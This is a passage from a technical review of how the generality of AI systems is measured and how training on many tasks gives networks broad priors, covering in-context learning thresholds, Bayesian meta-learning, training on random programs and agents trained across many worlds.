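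Krakauer sees further signs of specialisation in what is left of the five sets of scores after he removes the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are then negative, and the average is −0.24. This average is weak evidence, because removing the first component would produce a value close to it anyway. That component is nearly a plain total of the five scores, so each model's five remainders add up to almost zero. If the remainders added up to exactly zero and varied equally, their average correlation would have to be −1/4.

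Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a far larger sample, 4,395 models tested on 19 sets of questions. The average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for the number of parameters in each model. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for size, and that it disappears in a statistical model that takes size into account, where the two largest factors account for 41% and 36%. But the statistical model also puts the scores on a different scale, and Kearns got almost the same split, 41% and 37%, when he changed the scale and left size out. The single dominant factor therefore seems to disappear mainly because of the change in scale.

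Size could produce a general factor because larger networks have a better general method, or because they have room for more separate skills. As an extreme example of the second, if 100 lookup tables of different sizes each contained a random selection of the answers to ten long tests, the bigger tables would do better on every test. The first component would then account for nearly all the variation in scores, even though none of the tables could answer a new question.

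### Measuring one system's generality

A general factor describes differences within a group, so it can't show how general any one member is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have developed a measure for individuals, based on how success falls as tasks become more difficult. They reason that a system with limited resources can't do everything, but is general if it can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty.

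Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system gets right. Its *capability* Ψ is the area under this curve. M is the same area with each success weighted by its difficulty:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh.

The *spread* is √(2M − Ψ²), and *generality* is 1 divided by the spread. The spread is zero if the system gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. It grows as the system fails more easy tasks and passes more hard ones. The table compares three imaginary systems on tasks whose difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

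| Tasks the system gets right | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| All up to 4, half from 4 to 6, none above | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

All three would get the same average score on a test with equal numbers of tasks at each level. The third might be a system that knows everything about half the subjects and nothing about the rest.

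The measure can differ sharply from a general factor. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation, but some individuals were very general. On letter puzzles like those in the C-Test, two simple programs designed around regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult puzzles based on such steps but failed easier ones of other kinds. The programs were capable but less general than most of the humans.

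How general a system appears depends on how difficulty is measured. If difficulty means difficulty for humans, a chess program has low generality, because it solves some very hard problems but fails trivial ones, such as naming the colour of the board. A scale based on what is difficult for computers would make humans look less general, since they fail at long multiplications that any calculator can do. The letter-puzzle study avoided both scales by using the C-Test's measure of complexity, which doesn't depend on any population.

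The measure also doesn't depend on how a system gets its answers, so Block's machine would score as perfectly general on any test that fits into an hour's conversation.

### Breadth without a single capacity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that general intelligence is just the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, so they don't expect a single capacity behind it. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI systems combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that people don't. On this view, a good IQ score may indicate wider abilities in a human, but it doesn't justify the same conclusion about a machine.

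Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat isolated failures in the same way. An image classifier can give a completely wrong label to an image that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Some critics conclude from the mistakes that the classifier never understood anything, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to features of the images that people can't see.

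The comparison is fair for a single failure, but it can't excuse an unlimited number of them. If generality is breadth, each failure counts against it a little, and measuring their combined effect requires a broad sample of tasks.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that reducing intelligence to one number loses a lot of information if different abilities are only weakly correlated. The benchmark results suggest that the loss is fairly small when we compare language models with each other. It would be much larger if we compared a language model, a chess program and a dolphin, whose strengths have little in common. A single scale can therefore be useful within one family of systems but misleading when we compare different families.

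### Three criteria that can disagree

These arguments rely on three different criteria for calling a system general: the range of tasks it can already do, how efficiently it can learn something new (which Chollet's formal measure is meant to capture), and whether its success comes from an internal mechanism that works across tasks. The criteria often agree, but they conflict in cases like these.

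| System | Range of performance | Cheap to teach something new | Shared internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | Wide, for an hour | No | No |
| A thousand specialist programs with a switch | Wide | No | No |
| One fixed program that uses the same rules for many tasks | Wide | No | Yes |
| Human newborn | Very narrow | Yes | Disputed |

The newborn fails the first criterion completely, which is a good reason not to use that criterion alone. But the fixed program would be more useful than the newborn to someone who needs a translator today. The last entry for the newborn is uncertain because psychologists disagree about how much of the mind consists of special-purpose mechanisms.

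Block's machine shows why the second criterion is hard to apply from the outside. The judge who taught it a card game would conclude that it learns quickly. Only someone who knew what the machine contained from the start could see that it had learned nothing. A measure of learning therefore needs some information about a system's internals or history, even if it doesn't require a particular mechanism.

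Researchers who can alter a system can investigate its mechanism more directly by disabling one part and repeating the tests. In the collection of specialists, disabling one program would ruin performance on one task without affecting the others. Disabling an ability that every task relied on would lower all the scores. In a system built like Thomson's model, disabling one of the 1,000 elements would slightly lower the scores on about half the tests.

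## How can experience of many tasks turn into a general prior?

A learner can acquire an ability that serves many tasks without anyone building it in. Training the learner on many tasks together may be enough, even if the only objective is to reduce errors.

### Fewer examples for each task

Jonathan Baxter developed a theory in the 1990s of how a learner can acquire a general prior from many tasks. His main paper, *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, which appeared online in 2011, describes a learner that draws its tasks from an *environment*, a set of related tasks with a probability for each. In one example, each task is to tell one handwritten character from all the others. Correcting small rotations and differences in size helps with every character, so it is a good inductive bias for the whole environment. Training on a single character doesn't show which biases would help with the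 others.

Baxter shows that a learner needs roughly a + b/n examples of each task if it learns n tasks together. Here a is about how many examples it would need of each task if it already had the right bias, and b is the number of extra examples needed to find that bias, which are divided among the tasks. Suppose a is 10 and b is 1,000. The learner then needs 1,010 examples to learn one task alone, 110 of each to learn ten tasks together, and 20 of each to learn a hundred. The hundred tasks take 2,000 examples in total, compared with 101,000 if it learned them separately.

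*Learning Model Bias*, an early paper posted online in 2019, applies this to a neural network in which all tasks share the layers that process the input, but each task has its own output layers. The number of parameters in one task's output layers determines a, and the number in the shared layers determines b. Learning n tasks together cuts the examples needed per task by a factor of almost n if nearly all the parameters are shared, but saves almost nothing if most of them belong to individual tasks.

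Baxter tested this on strings of ten binary digits containing from one to four 1s. The right label depended only on the number of 1s, which allowed 14 different tasks. A network trained on 131 examples of one task labelled every string correctly, but its shared layers didn't distinguish strings with two, three and four 1s, because these all had the same label in that task. With 13 training tasks and only 31 examples of each, the shared layers in effect learned to count the 1s, and separated all four groups perfectly.

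The theory assumes that new tasks come from the same environment as the old ones. It guarantees only that the learner will do about as well on new tasks as on the training tasks, and it may do poorly on both if the tasks have nothing in common. The learner must also start with a range of possible biases that includes a good one.

In *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, Baxter describes the environment as a prior. How often each task occurs is a fact about the world, and a learner can discover it by sampling tasks. Someone who knows how faces vary can learn to recognise a new face from a few pictures, whereas a network without that knowledge typically needs thousands. A learner that already knows the true prior gains nothing from learning several tasks together.

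### From log loss to Bayes' rule

Baxter's learner receives examples grouped by task and searches for a bias that suits all the tasks. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a network trained to predict sequences can acquire the environment's prior without this grouping or search.

Training repeats three steps. The trainer picks a task θ with probability P(θ), lets it generate a sequence x, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its loss on x. The loss is the code length −log₂ π(x), where π(x) is the probability that the network gave to the sequence. The network never learns which task it was facing, and its memory starts afresh with each sequence. Its expected loss is

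Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) [−log₂ π(x)].

The loss depends on the sequence but not on the task that produced it, so we can add up the tasks first. The expected loss is then

Σ_x P(x) [−log₂ π(x)], where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ).

P(x) is how often x occurs in training, whichever task produces it. The expected code length is shortest when π(x) equals P(x) for every sequence, so the best possible network reproduces this mixture of tasks. Its forecast for a symbol y after a history h is P(hy)/P(h), which Bayes' rule turns into

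Σ_θ P(θ | h) P(y | θ, h).

The network therefore averages the forecasts suited to the different tasks, weighting each forecast by the probability of its task given the history. This is Bayesian prediction, and the prior P(θ) is the frequency of each task in training.

The repeat and change worlds show why the network doesn't need to calculate with Bayes' rule. Suppose its training data are 1,000 strings, half from each world. About 450 strings from the repeat world begin with a repeat, and so do about 50 from the change world. The next step is another repeat in about 405 of the 450 and 5 of the 50, or 410 out of 500. A network that matches this frequency will give a second repeat a probability of 82%, which is the Bayesian answer. If three quarters of the strings came from the repeat world, the frequency would be 87%.

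After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts to each new sequence only through its memory of the symbols so far. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. *Meta-learning* is training across many tasks so that a system learns new ones faster. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), the result holds only if the network can represent the Bayesian predictor and training fully converges.

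Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory units on sequences of ten coin flips. Its memory behaved much like a program that counts heads and tails, reaching similar states after heads-tails and tails-heads. This is more informative than the forecasts alone, because a small lookup table could make the same forecasts by storing the 1,023 histories that can come before the tenth flip. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with exact Bayesian predictors and gamblers. They found that the two kinds of system behaved alike, and that one could approximately simulate the other's internal workings.

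A coin is harder to predict when its bias changes without warning. The experiments in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) used several such sources. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues review their own group's work in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026). They report that over 256 flips, the trained networks' total loss was only about a hundredth of a bit above that of the exact Bayesian method. A network trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, as does the exact method for the first pattern.

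### Two coins or every coin

The prior that a learner gets from training can also stop it from learning. Suppose half its training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. After h heads and t tails in a new sequence, the odds that it comes from the 80% coin are 4^(h − t) to 1. The learner gives heads a probability of 50% when the totals are equal, 68% when heads is one ahead and 76% when it is two ahead. Its forecast always stays between 20% and 80%, so it can't learn the correct probability for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

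If we give this learner a fair coin, its forecast never settles on 50%. It swings between about 20% and about 80% as the lead switches between heads and tails. After 1,000 flips, there is a 92% chance that one side leads by at least four, which puts the forecast within a quarter of a percentage point of 20% or 80%. More data make the learner more confident, even though it is wrong. After 512 heads and 488 tails, its odds in favour of the 80% coin are about 280 trillion to 1.

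A learner trained on coins of every bias, in equal numbers, learns Laplace's rule, so its forecasts for a fair coin approach 50%. The table gives the expected code lengths for 1,000 flips if both learners have trained perfectly.

| Coin | Trained on 20% and 80% | Trained on every bias |
|---|---|---|
| 80% heads | 723 | 726 |
| 50% heads | 1,298 | 1,004 |

Compared with the two-coin learner, the more broadly trained learner needs about 3 more bits on the 80% coin and almost 300 fewer on the fair one. Always answering 50% would take 1,000 bits for either coin, so the two-coin learner does much worse on the fair coin than a system that ignores the data.

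Showing the broader learner some flips first can't turn it into the narrower one. Any sequence of flips makes it favour biases near a single value, so no sequence will make it expect a bias of either 20% or 80% and nothing in between. Genewein and colleagues describe a general version of this limit. A suitable opening sequence can focus a perfectly trained learner on any one task that had some weight in training, but usually not on a mixture of several tasks, and never on a task that had no weight.

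*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) identifies a related weakness in agents that learn to act this way. In new situations they behave as if they knew how uncertain they were, whereas people tend to be wary when they notice that they lack knowledge. Changing the training procedure made the agents wary too. The two-coin learner is not wary in this sense, because its prior doesn't include the possibility that the coin is neither of the two.

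### Networks trained on random programs

A trainer who wants the widest possible prior can use the output of random programs as training data. This output follows Solomonoff's prior, so a network trained perfectly on it would make the same predictions as Solomonoff's method. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024).

The researchers used a simple programming language with seven instructions, which move along a memory tape, change the number stored there, jump to another part of the program or print a symbol. Some programs run for ever, so they stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. They proved that the generated data converge to Solomonoff's prior as such limits increase.

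Most random programs print dull strings, so the researchers favoured certain sequences of instructions, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. They proved that the prior remains universal as long as every finite program keeps some chance of appearing. The proof shows that changing the sampling odds has the same effect as switching to another reference machine, so training on random programs doesn't remove the dependence on the choice of machine.

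The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes, using 64 million sequences for each. Larger networks generally predicted the random programs' output better. All the networks beat a benchmark based on the length of the program that had printed each string, although they never saw the program. Beating this benchmark doesn't show that they came close to Solomonoff's predictor, which takes into account all the other programs that print the same string, and there may be many.

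Another experiment trained networks on binary strings in which the chance of a 1 depends on the last few symbols, and the number of symbols that matter varies. A practical Bayesian method exists for these strings, which allowed an exact comparison. Large transformers matched the Bayesian method, and large *LSTMs*, an older kind of network that updates a memory after each symbol, came very close.

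Grau-Moya and colleagues then took networks trained on random programs and tested them on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers showed a small gain in accuracy. This is evidence that training on random programs helps with other tasks, but not that it produces a broadly capable predictor. The researchers point out that their random programs don't necessarily favour tasks that matter to people, whereas text written by people does.

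### Why random data can help

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, used an even simpler source, passing random characters through neural networks with random parameters. This can't add information, but it adds structure, because some characters and patterns now recur within a string. The frequent characters differ from string to string, so a learner gains nothing by memorising them. But characters that are common early in a string tend to remain common later, and a learner can use that regularity on almost any kind of data.

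Bloem trained a transformer on these strings and tested it on six simple datasets it had never seen. It beat chance on all six and sometimes beat a standard method that predicts each character from up to five previous ones. Larger transformers did better. In another experiment, he continued the training on real data, including ordinary language and computer code. The earlier training on random data made the network learn faster and generalise better. Yet on some computer-generated data it still did worse than the standard method, even though he had designed the data to allow a better solution.

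Bloem describes this as a way to replace data with computation. The hope is to train a single network once, with a lot of computation, and then use it for many kinds of data. In his results, the network gets a useful head start but is still far from needing no further training.

### No free lunch among task distributions

If a learner gets its prior from many tasks, nobody has to write the prior down, but the learner still needs a source of tasks. Ebtekar and colleagues showed that a learner can infer nothing about the next problem from earlier ones if every sequence of problems counts equally.

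The computer scientists Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost examined this difficulty in 2005. They started from what they called the "weak assumption of machine learning" (quoted in Sterkenburg's lecture slides), which is that the world doesn't present all learning problems equally often. This isn't enough by itself, because an uneven distribution could favour almost any method, as the card dealer example showed. They therefore added a stronger assumption, that we know something useful about the distribution, and argued that meta-learning is a natural way to use this knowledge.

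A learner can gain that knowledge from past tasks only if future tasks resemble them. This is Hume's problem of induction, applied to tasks instead of observations. Liu and Guyon (2021), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, ask when experience of earlier tasks can "defeat" the no-free-lunch theorem by helping to choose an algorithm for a new task. They assume the resemblance by treating all tasks as independent draws from one distribution.

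Bloem assumes only that a computer fed with random bits could have produced the data. This assumption is so broad that nearly everyone would accept it for real data, but it does not determine the weights, which depend on the reference machine.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that every algorithm that works from data alone needs a justification for its inductive bias. This also applies to a trained network with fixed parameters. Broad training provides a justification that a hand-written prior may lack, because the network's bias has worked on past tasks. This justifies the bias on future tasks only to the extent that they resemble the past ones.

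### Close to optimal on average

The derivation assumes perfect training, but real networks have a limited number of parameters and don't reach the minimum loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated that if a predictor's expected total loss is η bits above the minimum, its total squared error, averaged over tasks in their training proportions, grows by at most about 0.7η. But on a single task with training weight w, the increase can be of the order of η/w, which may be very large for a rare task.

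Suppose a task always produces the same long binary string, and only one training sequence in a million begins as this string does. Suppose also that we change a perfect predictor so that, after that beginning, it gives both symbols a probability of 50% for the next 10,000 steps. This adds at most 10,000 bits of loss in one sequence in a million, or 0.01 bits per sequence on average, which hardly anyone would notice. Yet on that task, the predictor now does no better than chance for 10,000 symbols, although the string is perfectly predictable.

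The fair coin poses a similar problem for the two-coin learner. In 100 flips, a fair coin produces between 40 and 60 heads 96% of the time, whereas either of the training coins does so about four times in a million. A network trained on 100,000 sequences of 100 flips would probably never have seen one with a count in that range. We could then infer almost nothing from its training loss about its forecasts for a fair coin, which might be better or worse than the Bayesian ones.

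Li and Teng also bound the increase in average error when the proportions of the tasks change after training. If no task becomes more than C times as common as before, the increase is at most of the order of log C + Cη. This supports training more on important but rare tasks. For a family of tasks with one millionth of the training weight, the Cη term is a million times η, but it falls to 100η if trainers raise the family's share to 1%. The same reasoning covers a change of reference machine, but C can then be as large as 4ᶜ, where the lowercase c is the constant in the invariance theorem, so the guarantee may be useless if the two machines are very different.

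Large language models depart from the Bayesian ideal. Suppose a Bayesian predictor of coin flips gives heads a probability of 70%. Its possible forecasts for heads after one more flip, weighted by the probability it gives each result, must also average 70%. Fabian Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically broke this rule. Genewein and colleagues cite this finding and reply that the theory describes only perfectly trained models. That is true, so the derivation alone isn't enough to predict how a particular model will behave.

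### A specialist in a very wide family

A perfectly trained learner would be a specialist in the whole family of tasks that had some weight in its training. That family can be enormous without hurting performance much, because the learner needs at most about 20 extra bits even for a task with a weight of one in a million. It can adapt to any task in the family without being told which one it faces. The two-coin learner works the same way, with a smaller family.

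The networks of Grau-Moya and colleagues specialise in strings of up to 256 symbols printed by programs that stop within 1,000 steps. When the researchers tested networks on strings of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, even on the binary sources where they had matched the exact Bayesian method, which works at any length. The LSTMs did better. The networks had therefore learned to forecast correctly within the training length, but the transformers had not learned a procedure that works beyond it.

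The Bayesian theory gives no guarantee for tasks that had no weight in training, and what a network does on them depends on its architecture. The evidence from unfamiliar kinds of data is mixed. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on various combinations of text, images and sound. The networks were good at compressing the kinds of data they had trained on, but usually did poorly on other kinds. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on text, compressed images to 48% of their original size and speech to 21%. Standard image and sound formats compressed them to 62% and 30%. These figures exclude the size of the model, which would outweigh the savings on a dataset of ordinary size.

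Genewein and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why large models do so well on apparently new tasks. The models' training may have been so broad that the tasks weren't new, or their architecture may generalise beyond the training distribution. These explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody has a good way of deciding what counts as a single task in a vast collection of text.

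## What happens in experiments as the range of training tasks widens?

Some networks learn to solve tasks that had no weight in their training, although the Bayesian theory doesn't guarantee this. Several groups have tried to find out when it happens by training the same kind of network on different numbers or ranges of tasks and comparing the results.

### From memorising tasks to learning them

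In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) turned one collection of handwritten digits, MNIST, into thousands of tasks. For each task, they scrambled the pixels of every image in the same random way and shuffled the ten labels, so that a 3 might have the label 7 in one task and 2 in another. A transformer saw a sequence of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next image. Its parameters stayed fixed during testing, so it could learn a new task only from the examples in the sequence, which is called in-context learning.

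A network trained on few tasks labelled images from those tasks correctly from the start of a sequence, and further examples made no difference, because it had memorised the tasks. With more training tasks, its accuracy rose over the course of a sequence, but only on tasks from training, so it was using the examples to identify the task. With at least 8,192 tasks, its accuracy also rose on new scramblings. A simpler network that saw only one image at a time never reached this stage. The number of tasks it could master grew in proportion to its size.

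The transformer trained on scrambled digits could also learn to label other kinds of image. The table compares its accuracy after 99 examples with that of a conventional network that adjusted its parameters after each example. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Images | Transformer trained on scrambled digits | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 70% |
| Clothing | 62% | 51% |
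| Japanese characters | 53% | 38% |
| Small colour photographs | 19% | 15% |
| House numbers | 15% | 10% |

The transformer had clearly learned something more widely useful than how to read digits. But the conventional network is a weak comparison, because it saw each example only once. Neither network did well on photographs, though accuracy on them rose to about 45% when the researchers replaced the raw pixels with features from a network already trained on photographs. The general method of learning worked much better when it could build on relevant knowledge.

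### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks simple enough that the best possible predictions can be calculated. Each task is like working out the prices of eight goods from the totals of several shopping baskets, except that prices and quantities can be negative and the totals contain some random error. The network sees up to 16 baskets, one at a time, and predicts each total before seeing it.

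Without the random error, eight baskets are enough to work out any list of eight prices. A learner that assumed only 64 price lists existed could usually identify the right one from the first basket, but it would get a new list wrong.

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of price lists and compared them with two ideal predictors. The first, a specialist, assumes only the training lists exist. The second, *ridge regression*, assumes prices follow a bell curve, so it can estimate any list. With up to about 64 training lists, the transformer behaved like the specialist. It was very accurate on the training lists and poor on new ones, like the learner trained on only two coins. As the number of lists grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and with enough lists it roughly matched ridge regression on new ones.

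The researchers found a threshold by training longer on the same lists. Below about 16,000 lists, extra training made the network more like the specialist. Above about 33,000, extra training made it more like ridge regression, even though the specialist's predictions would have given a lower training loss. The network's success on new tasks therefore depended on not minimising that loss. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a learner that fully optimises such an objective can't produce anything new.

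### Storing tasks or learning a rule

It may seem odd that a network would settle on a rule that gives it a higher training loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A specialist has to store every training task, so its description grows with the number of tasks. The description of a general rule stays the same length. In slightly simplified notation, they write the logarithm of the odds in favour of the specialist as

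γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC.

N is the amount of training, ΔL is the specialist's advantage in average loss, and ΔC is a penalty for its extra complexity. The constants α and γ describe how fast the network learns, and a third determines how heavily it penalises complexity. The network's predictions are an average of the specialist's and the general rule's, weighted by these odds. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the three constants from some training runs and used them to predict the outputs of transformers in the others. In regression, their formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the outputs.

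Adding tasks makes the specialist more complex and usually reduces its advantage in loss. Both changes favour the general rule. More training favours the specialist, though with diminishing effect. If α is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the training only doubles the first term. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks penalise complexity less and so memorise more.

Raventós and colleagues had found something similar. Their smaller network had a threshold of only 2,000 to 4,000 lists, and penalising large parameters lowered the larger network's threshold. But in the experiments with scrambled digits, the smallest networks failed on new tasks. These results are compatible if a network has to be big enough to carry out the general rule, but extra capacity beyond that makes it easier to store tasks instead.

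Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined networks on both sides of the transition. Their sequences move among ten states, and each task is a table giving the probability of every possible move. The researchers cut connections one at a time to see which mattered. A general network searched the sequence for earlier visits to the current state and averaged what had followed them. A specialised network summarised the whole sequence to identify the table, then retrieved the probabilities it had stored. Both networks adapt to their input, but only the search method works on a table that was absent from training.

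### How long does generality last?

Raventós and colleagues trained their small network for two million steps and saw no return to specialisation above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that this would last, because in their experiments even networks trained on many tasks slowly drifted back towards specialisation.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived when each kind of behaviour should appear. Their training data consist of documents, each on one of D topics, and a topic is just a set of probabilities for K possible words. For a new topic, the best rule gives each word a probability of (C + 1)/(t + K), where C is how often it has appeared among the first t words. With two words, this is Laplace's rule. The best specialist instead works out which of the D topics it is reading about. If each document has T words, learning the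 general rule takes about

K²/(2TG) documents,

where G is how much the rule reduces the average loss per word compared with giving every word the same probability. Learning the topics themselves takes about DK/T documents.

With 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, these formulas imply that a model needs about 17 documents to learn the general rule and 128 to learn the topics. It learns the general rule first only if there are many more than about 70 topics. Transformers followed both formulas closely. As the number of documents grew but the range of topics did not, their loss on new topics fell and then rose again as they specialised.

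Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that generality is temporary unless something restricts the network's parameters or its training. Gibson and colleagues have evidence that a network's own limits can be enough to make it permanent. As they increased the number of tables towards a second, higher threshold, the general phase lasted longer, roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the remaining distance. Halving that distance makes the phase last about four times as long, so at the threshold it should never end, though this is partly an extrapolation because no experiment can run for ever. The researchers think the network can't store and retrieve that many tables reliably.

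### The threshold and the number of dimensions

The number of tasks needed also depends on how many hidden numbers each task has. For 8, 16 and 32 prices, Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 lists, so doubling the number of prices doubled the threshold. Covering every possible list would take far more, since even with only ten values per price, there are 10⁸ lists of eight prices and 10³² lists of 32.

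The threshold can be much lower in networks that are less able to store tasks. In the simplified transformer studied in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), the transition comes when the number of training tasks exceeds the number of dimensions, whatever tasks the test contains. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), where tasks have ten dimensions, longer training made predictions on new tasks worse with ten training tasks but steadily better with 100. A figure such as 8,192 or 16,000 tasks therefore applies to one network and one kind of task.

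### Leaving out part of the range

New price lists in these experiments come from the same bell curve as the training lists. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by leaving a region of tasks out of training. If a task consists of three hidden numbers whose squares add up to 1, we can picture it as a point on a globe. They trained on tasks within a certain angle of the north pole and tested on the rest. An angle of 90° covers the northern hemisphere, and 120° reaches a third of the way from the equator to the south pole.

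Most of the experiments used ten hidden numbers and an unlimited supply of tasks. Networks trained on regions narrower than about 120° did well only within their region, although those trained on at least 45° had some success beyond it. Networks trained on wider regions did equally well everywhere, even near the south pole. Adding random error to the examples raised the threshold to about 135°. The threshold was the same for networks with two, three and ten layers.

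The share of possible tasks in the training region can't explain the transition. A region of 120° covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and 94% in ten, but the transition came at about the same angle in both. Each missing task is the exact opposite of a task in the training region, with every sign reversed, so a method that solves one also solves the other if it reverses the sign of its answers. This is also true of regions between 90° and 120°, but those were not wide enough. An ideal Bayesian specialist would fail on all the missing tasks, because it can only choose among tasks in the region.

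Goddard and colleagues then also varied the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. With few tasks, networks did badly on new ones everywhere. With many tasks from a narrow region, they could solve new tasks only in that region. They needed many tasks from a wide region to succeed everywhere. But the specialised networks needed fewer examples to do well on tasks in their own region.

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a simplified transformer. Suppose that only apples and bread have a price in some training lists, and only apples and cheese do in the others. After training on both kinds, the network can handle lists in which all three have a price, although none appeared in training. It can't handle lists in which dates have a price, because dates never had one in training. More generally, the network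 succeeds on any combination of directions that occurred in training but fails on new directions. This is consistent with an experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), whose transformers failed on regression tasks at right angles to the training tasks. The result doesn't explain the 120° threshold, since even a narrow region around the pole contains a little of every direction.

Transformers often make almost no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. Kwon and colleagues also show how training on a mixture of tasks that share some structure can shorten this slow period. In the simplified model, the network spends the slow period learning what the tasks have in common, such as the price of apples, and then learns the differences quickly. But simply adding tasks can lengthen the slow period. Kirsch and colleagues found that it grew longer with more scramblings, and that it disappeared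 if part of the training data used the same labels throughout.

### Outside the training families

A network can also be trained on a huge number of tasks from only a few families. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained networks on about a billion functions. In one experiment, half of the functions depended on all 20 inputs and half on only two. After 16 examples, the network predicted either kind about as well as a network trained on that kind alone. Having to identify the family reduced its accuracy almost not at all, as with the mixtures of predictors in the coin example.

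In another experiment, the two families were straight lines and waves. The network could continue either one, but its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a line and a wave added together in similar proportions. It also failed on waves with extreme frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. A billion functions is far above the thresholds in the other experiments, so a large number of tasks is not enough to prevent these failures.

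This failure is compatible with the result about combinations of directions because the two cases are different. One fixed calculation can estimate all the prices in a list, so an unfamiliar combination of prices doesn't require a new calculation. Fitting a line and fitting a wave are probably separate skills for the network, and neither skill can fit the sum of a line and a wave.

Networks can sometimes combine what they learned separately. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tested a network that predicts what will happen next in small simulated worlds. The network trained on worlds with one mechanism each and was then tested on worlds with two. It got 31.6% of predictions right without examples from the new world and 69.3% with 256 examples. It had more trouble with a new kind of rule, a gate that blocked sideways movement. Examples improved its overall accuracy but reduced it in the cases where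 the gate should have blocked something, because the network often predicted movement through the gate.

### Agents trained on many worlds and games

Simulated worlds can offer much more variety than price lists. In 2023 Google DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* introduced AdA, an agent trained in XLand 2.0, which generates three-dimensional worlds with different goals, rules and fellow players. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It can attempt a task several times, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts. AdA adapts to new tasks in a few attempts without changing its parameters. But the test tasks also came from XLand 2.0, so the experiment shows breadth only within one very large family of tasks.

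Agents trained in this way sometimes transfer further. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that trained on tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and could then balance a pole on a cart. According to the survey, such results are difficult to compare because a "new" task may differ only in the position of the goal or may be a different game, depending on the benchmark.

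Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, allows both kinds of test. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on more varied environments improved results on new ones, but entirely new environments remained difficult for every method. The learning method also matters. *METTA* (2026) reports that its agent beat competing methods by up to about 40 percentage points on task families not included in training.

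*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes new tasks in a familiar game from new games. It cites an agent that was trained further and then completed more of the steps in two unfamiliar side quests. Its success rate rose from 34% to 80% on one quest and from 48% to 84% on the other. The improvement was large, but the game was not new to the agent.

*NitroGen* (2026) tests transfer to new games. Its network learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of video of more than 1,000 games. On unfamiliar games, its success rate was up to 52% higher than that of networks trained from scratch. That is a relative increase, such as from 25% to 38%, and it was the best result, not the average. The comparison measures how much the earlier training helps the network learn a new game, not how well it can play one without practice.

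*Stratagem* (2026) tested whether training a language model on games would improve its reasoning on other tasks. In six of nine tests, training on several games gave better results than training on one. The biggest improvement was 6.7 percentage points on a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, which amounts to two more correct answers. In the other three tests, training on a single game that exercised the relevant skill worked better than training on several.

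### Why some kinds of breadth help more than others

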